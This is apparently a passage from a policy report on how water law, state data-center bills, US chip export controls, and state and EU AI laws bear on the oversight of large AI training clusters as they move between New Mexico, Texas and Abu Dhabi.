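A change in the law, such as Idaho's new restrictions on cooling water, offers another test. If such rules drive projects away, the number of proposals in Idaho should fall relative to similar parts of neighboring states. If the rules mainly change cooling, the number of proposals should hold steady while the share using dry cooling rises. Researchers would need to know how each site releases its heat, and that information is often missing. Stewart-Frey and colleagues found no public environmental planning documents and no information on the cooling system or type of water for the vast majority of the California data centers they mapped.

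### State bills in 2025 and 2026

State legislators have introduced many bills about data centers' water use and passed few of them. Anderson and Stellato reprint 23 measures and give the status of each as of June 2026. In the table, companion bills count as one, and South Carolina's measure, which includes both reporting and cooling rules, is in the third row.

| Type of measure | Enacted | Pending | Failed or vetoed |
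|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of water use | 1 (Utah) | 6 | 1 |
| Special permits for data centers | 2 (Florida, Minnesota) | 1 | 2 |
| Other rules on cooling, supply or conservation | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tax exemptions that mention water | 2 (Kansas, Washington) | 0 | 1 |
| Changes to prior appropriation | 1 (Idaho) | 0 | 0 |

The 23 measures are a selection, so the share that passed does not show how often such measures pass nationally. Masanet cites a count of more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use introduced since January 2025. ITIF counts more than 200 data center bills of all kinds introduced in 2025 and more than 40 enacted.

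Of the six enacted measures, only those in Florida, Idaho and Minnesota let a state limit a data center's water. Florida requires a hearing before a large data center can get a water permit, and the use must be consistent with the public interest. The state must also require reclaimed water where it is available and practical. These conditions apply to a data center that seeks its own permit, so one that buys water from a city could probably avoid them.

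The other three laws are unlikely to make a developer choose another state. Utah requires new large data centers to report their expected withdrawals before construction and their actual withdrawals afterward, with a fine of up to $100 a day for failing to file a complete report. Washington encourages water conservation but doesn't require it for its tax exemption. Kansas's exemption covers water-saving equipment. Both exemptions are more likely to attract data centers than to deter them.

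Some of the pending bills are much stricter. South Carolina's bill would ban evaporative cooling and forbid data centers to use groundwater or city water for cooling. One Iowa bill would require any data center that expands or renovates to limit water use across the whole facility to 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. An AI cluster with dry coolers could meet that limit easily, but an older site with cooling towers might need new equipment.

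Gravel2Gavel reports that the governors of California and New Jersey vetoed even modest disclosure bills, partly over concerns about economic competitiveness and the exposure of company secrets. Some officials evidently believe that developers will avoid a state with burdensome rules. But a company may dislike disclosure for reasons unrelated to getting water, so the vetoes are weak evidence about water rights.

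Anderson and Stellato do not name any project that moved because of these laws. Idaho's law passed in April, so it is too early to expect much evidence from there. A developer that has since chosen another state might not have announced its new site yet.

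## Which governments can oversee a cluster

Governments can oversee an AI cluster through its site or through the companies that build and use it. Powers over the site cover land, water, air pollution, electricity and entry to the buildings, and apply only within the county, state or country that holds them. Other powers apply to the developer that trains the model, the chips it uses or the market where it sells, and most of these still apply if the cluster moves.

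Water law gives governments power over a cluster's site. Research on data centers' water use has developed largely separately from research on AI governance, and neither field has measured how oversight would change if water constraints forced a cluster to move. Any answer is therefore an inference from the terms of the laws.

### Powers over the site

Counties and cities can zone land, sell it and offer tax breaks, although at Utah's Stratos project a state development authority has taken over most of these powers. State agencies issue permits for wells and gas-turbine emissions. Utilities and their regulators control the grid connection. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. At a dry-cooled campus, such an order would affect computing more directly than a water cutoff would.

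Inspection powers are narrow. A water official can read a meter and an air official can test an exhaust stack, but neither may examine what the servers are computing. Police or federal agents can enter the site and seize servers if a judge grants a warrant, which requires evidence of a crime.

Control of the site also matters most during training. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer can copy them elsewhere. A model with 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would take less than half an hour to copy at 10 gigabits a second. A government that shut the building the next day would stop further training there but would not control the model.

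### What a water permit can require

A water permit, often issued after public notice and a hearing, can limit pumping and require meters, reports and conservation. Some pending state bills would add stronger penalties. According to Anderson and Stellato, one Iowa bill would let the state audit and inspect data centers and suspend their construction or operating permits for breaking water rules. A Missouri bill would fine an AI data center up to $50,000 a day for failing to install a required closed-loop system. Suspending an operating permit could halt the computing, but the state would have to show a violation of water or environmental rules, even if it thought the model was dangerous.

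A water agency has only the powers that lawmakers give it. In New Mexico, an opponent of a cluster's water permit could argue that a dangerous AI model would harm the public welfare. A court would probably find that harm irrelevant to the permit, because it would be the same if the cluster used no water. Utah's House Bill 60 almost rules out the argument by limiting the state engineer to considering effects on water.

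An agency that made safety tests a condition of a permit would have a similar problem. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida water agency refused a landowner a permit unless he gave up more of his land or paid for work on public wetlands elsewhere. The US Supreme Court held that such demands must be closely connected and roughly proportional to the project's effects. The case concerned land and money, so it would not settle a dispute over AI testing, but a developer would surely cite it.

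### Controls on the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced AI chips need a license, based on the chip, its destination, its user and its use. The rules normally do not affect chips that an American company installs and uses in New Mexico or Texas, because the company is not exporting them.

The bureau changed these controls several times in 2026. In January it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also screen out unauthorized remote users. In guidance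 issued on May 31, the bureau told exporters to keep seeking licenses for chips meant for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from the same group of countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

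Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, with eight chips in a 10.2-kilowatt server, the threshold works out as follows:

1,979 × 8 bits = about 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

760 chips ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts = about 970 kilowatts

A data center therefore reaches the threshold by renting out roughly a megawatt of H100 servers to these companies, which is a thousandth of the power of a 1-gigawatt cluster. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a data center using them would reach the threshold with less power.

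The rule counts computing power across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large customer among several small sites. It also applies when an owner abroad changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier services are contestable. The public can comment until January 19.

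The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet its conditions. It also repeals most of a January 2025 rule that would have set up worldwide licensing. The repealed parts include a control on exporting the weights of certain models, so a developer that moves its weights to a cluster abroad no longer has to consider that control.

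### The conditions on the UAE

The United Arab Emirates got its own arrangement in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), chips still need a license unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers three groups:

| Approved in the UAE | Limits |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
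| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Expires April 6, 2027, unless the bureau acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a license or the bureau's approval to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi. G42 and Core42 are supposed to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means.

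Approved companies must still follow the bureau's separate rules on end uses and end users. These include the November remote-access rule, so even an approved company in Abu Dhabi would need a license before supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold. Under the terms announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), computing at the campus that includes Stargate UAE is also reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, with checks on their customers.

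Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to license-free chips for G42, citing reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration over such licenses. The change reduces oversight because each license application gave officials a chance to refuse or add conditions before the chips left. The end-use rules depend more on discovering violations afterward. However, the bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and can reconsider G42's approval at the April deadline.

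### Laws that follow the developer or the market

Federal testing of new models is formally voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, has agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," according to Pillsbury.

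Under President Trump's executive order on AI model review, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory license (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers.

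The government can also act without a developer's agreement. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as unprecedented. The order applied to the models wherever their servers were, and no water or land agency has comparable power.

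California, New York and the European Union have binding laws on advanced models. All three use the amount of computation in training as part of their test:

| Law | What triggers it | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
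| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar size and revenue tests, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines for these models possible since August 2026 | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; the law presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports; the European Commission can demand access, restrict a model or impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

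A large cluster crosses these thresholds quickly. The computation in a training run is approximately:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster with one gigawatt of H100 servers has about 784,000 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, the cluster passes the European threshold in about nine hours and the American ones in less than four days, wherever it is built.

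New York's law is a partial exception to the rule that location does not matter, because it could apply to a developer just for developing a model at a cluster in the state. But a large developer would almost certainly offer its model to New Yorkers anyway, which would also bring it under the law. Federal action is the more serious uncertainty for both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could block one.

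### Moving a cluster from New Mexico to Texas and Abu Dhabi

Suppose a developer headquartered in California plans a 1-gigawatt cluster in New Mexico. The developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, offers its models in New York and the EU, and is on the approved list for the UAE. A water dispute leads it to build in Texas instead, and it later moves the project to Abu Dhabi.

| Power | New Mexico | Texas | Abu Dhabi |
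|---|---|---|---|
| Water | State engineer, with public protests and a hearing | A city, or a groundwater district if there is one; the state for river water | The emirate's government and its companies |
| Power plants and grid | State regulators | State regulators; grid operator can order emergency cuts | The emirate's government and its companies |
| Entry and seizure | State or federal officers with a warrant | The same | UAE authorities; US officers need their cooperation |
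| US chip export controls | Normally none | Normally none | Approved status or a license, plus the end-use rules |
| Federal testing, California, New York and EU laws | Apply | Apply | Apply |

The move to Texas takes the cluster out of the New Mexico state engineer's authority and ends the public's chance to protest in New Mexico, but it hardly changes anyone's power over the model. Texas has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that bans a short list of intentional misuses. It covers anyone who develops an AI system in the state, but also companies that do business there, so the developer was probably subject to it before the move.

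The move to Abu Dhabi would change oversight much more. American officers could no longer search the site without the UAE's help, and a US state court could not halt construction. The UAE would gain physical control of the chips and any weights stored on them. It already supplies the water and electricity, so it could stop the cluster by cutting them off, without needing an AI law.

The U.S. government would keep considerable power over the developer. A court could order the company to produce records it controls abroad, and the Commerce Department could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Such a letter might be even more disruptive in Abu Dhabi, where many of the people running the cluster would probably be foreign nationals. The United States would lose the power to enter the building, but the move would give it some legal control over the hardware by bringing the chips under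 export rules that did not affect them in New Mexico.

If an Emirati company instead trained its own model on the same site, it might never join the voluntary federal tests, and California would have trouble enforcing its law against a company with no business in the state. The EU could act only if the company offered the model there. Changing the developer would therefore affect oversight more than changing the site did.

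The Abu Dhabi site also faces risks that no oversight law addresses. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus after the Iran war prompted officials to reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

### Limits on a state's control of water

American states control most water rights because Congress has let them. The Reclamation Act of 1902 requires the federal government to follow state law when it distributes water from its irrigation projects. In *California v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a state may attach conditions to such a project unless they conflict with what Congress has ordered. Congress could override state water law for data centers, though it might have to compensate owners whose rights it took.

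Federal land is a partial exception. When the federal government sets land aside for a purpose such as a national park or a military base, it reserves enough unclaimed water to fulfill that purpose. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1978), the Supreme Court limited this reserved right to the land's primary purposes. So a company that leases ordinary federal land for a data center usually still needs a water right under state law.

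It is less clear which governments can oversee clusters at the Energy Department's sites. In July 2025, the department chose four of them for private AI data centers, including Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory has a federal reserved water right of up to 35,000 acre-feet a year, which covers cooling for its own operations. If a company could use that water for a commercial cluster, it might argue that Idaho's ban on evaporative cooling did not apply. The state could reply that selling AI services is not one of the laboratory's primary purposes.

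Tribes also have reserved water rights. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that creating a reservation also reserved water for it. The priority date is usually the day the reservation was created, so many of these rights are senior to those of nearby cities and farms. A tribe does not lose its right by leaving water unused. The Gila River Indian Community, near Phoenix, has settled rights to about 650,000 acre-feet a year, according to Anderson and Stellato. That would be enough for about fifty 1-gigawatt clusters whose cooling towers use 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, although the community needs water for its own farms and other uses.

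A tribe usually needs permission from Congress to lease water for use off its reservation. If the tribe has permission, a developer could get senior water by negotiating with it instead of buying out a farm. A tribe that hosted a cluster on its own land would also be the landlord, and could ask for lease terms that a state engineer could not put in a permit, such as regular reports on what the cluster was training. A city or county that sells land or grants a tax break has some of the same freedom to bargain.

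In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and Clean Water Act permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them, but the order does not change who owns water. The Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2026 that it would not set national standards for data centers, so most decisions about their water remain with states and localities.

Federal permits under the Clean Water Act have also become less common at construction sites. These permits cover the filling or pollution of streams and wetlands, not the right to take water. A 2023 Supreme Court decision greatly reduced the number of streams and wetlands the act protects. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes a Politico review of 95 federal documents and permit records that found at least 26 data centers with streamlined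 permits and dozens more with none. The developers of a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, withdrew their permit request after concluding that the wetlands there were no longer federally protected.

### Should opponents of AI use water permits?

Permits give the public information that AI laws mostly do not. Near Canton, Ohio, a resident told Willson that she learned of a data center only after construction equipment had arrived. The project already had its one required federal permit, which the public had no chance to comment on. According to Anderson and Stellato, newly public reports show that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's yearly consumption. A water application may be the first document to describe a project's size and owner, which gives residents a chance to debate it.

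Governments can learn much less about the AI itself from water figures. A cluster that consumes 1,000 acre-feet a year could have about 78 megawatts of computing if it uses 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 390 megawatts if it uses 0.36. A dry-cooled cluster of any size could use almost no water. Even with a perfect estimate of computing power, a government could not tell whether a cluster was training a new model or answering customers' questions. Records of electricity and chip purchases are better evidence of a cluster's size, and only the developer can explain what it is training.

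Using a water dispute to delay a cluster is harder to justify, though delay can be useful if lawmakers or safety researchers need time to prepare for a new model. The dispute delays one building, and the developer can go on training at its other clusters. Project Jupiter, for example, lost its new well for 25 days. Nobody has to use the extra time to make the model safer. The delay also depends on how much water the site needs, so a cluster with cooling towers that runs ordinary business software could wait for years while a dry-cooled one trains a far more dangerous model.

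Using water permits to govern AI would also damage water law. Farmers, towns and other applicants need officials to judge requests by their effect on water. If an agency refused a permit because it disliked the applicant's product, a court would probably overturn the decision, and the legislature might respond by narrowing the public's right to object. Utah's lawmakers have already shown that they can narrow that right quickly.

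Water management alone is a strong reason to require developers to disclose their water use, and disclosure may also help people watching AI companies. What a model might do is a weak reason to refuse water, so people who want a government to inspect or stop a model need a law that gives some agency that job. They can still oppose a cluster for several reasons at once, as long as they give the water agency evidence about water.

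### Chips as a point of control

Much of the thinking behind the newer controls appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that computing hardware is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because they need so many chips and so much power. Governments can keep chips from particular users because chips are physical. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Only a few companies can design and make the most advanced ones.

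According to Sastry and colleagues, governments could use these features to learn who is training large models, direct computing toward or away from particular uses, and enforce rules by cutting off access. The thresholds in California and the EU serve the first purpose, and American export controls serve the other two.

The paper also set out objections to its own proposal. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so over time more of these models fall below a fixed threshold. Some dangerous systems, such as specialized biology models, may never need much computation. Monitoring chips could expose private or commercial information, and controlling access to them could concentrate power in a few governments and companies. These objections are serious, but they apply mainly to rules that rely on computation alone, and less to a law that uses computation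 to decide which developers must test their models and report the results.

The repeal of the 2025 worldwide licensing rule suggests that politics also limits US control over chips. The US government could legally ration chips to most of the world, but it dropped the plan within months, after companies and allies protested. Morrison Foerster describes the replacement as narrower controls aimed at particular customers and countries.

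### Who has sovereignty over a cluster

Many governments want clusters on their own territory so that they do not depend on foreign companies. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu divide this goal into three levels: the location of the data center, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. A government can have control at one level but depend on another country at a different level.

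Microsoft's Fairwater campus is American at all three levels. Google's planned data center in Cerrillos is on Chilean territory, but an American company owns it. Stargate UAE has an Emirati site and builder but American operators and chips. Water law can influence only the first level, because a water agency has no say over who owns the cluster or makes its chips.

This framework explains why a country can host a large cluster and still have little say over the AI trained there. It is less useful for judging how much each level matters. Chile could close a Google building immediately, while an American order might take weeks to affect the same servers. American companies may also resist their own government, so a company's nationality does not guarantee Washington's control. The paper's survey covers public cloud services, but some of the largest AI clusters serve only one or two developers.

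Syed and colleagues define sovereign AI as a country's ability to govern important AI systems under its own law while keeping enough control over its data, computing, models and safety measures. They overstate the UAE's position when they say it "maximizes sovereignty" by spending heavily on its own infrastructure. The UAE controls the site and has money to expand it, but American conditions limit who may use the campus and how long G42 can receive chips without a license. Even if Abu Dhabi built all the desalination plants the campus might need, it would still need American approval for more chips.
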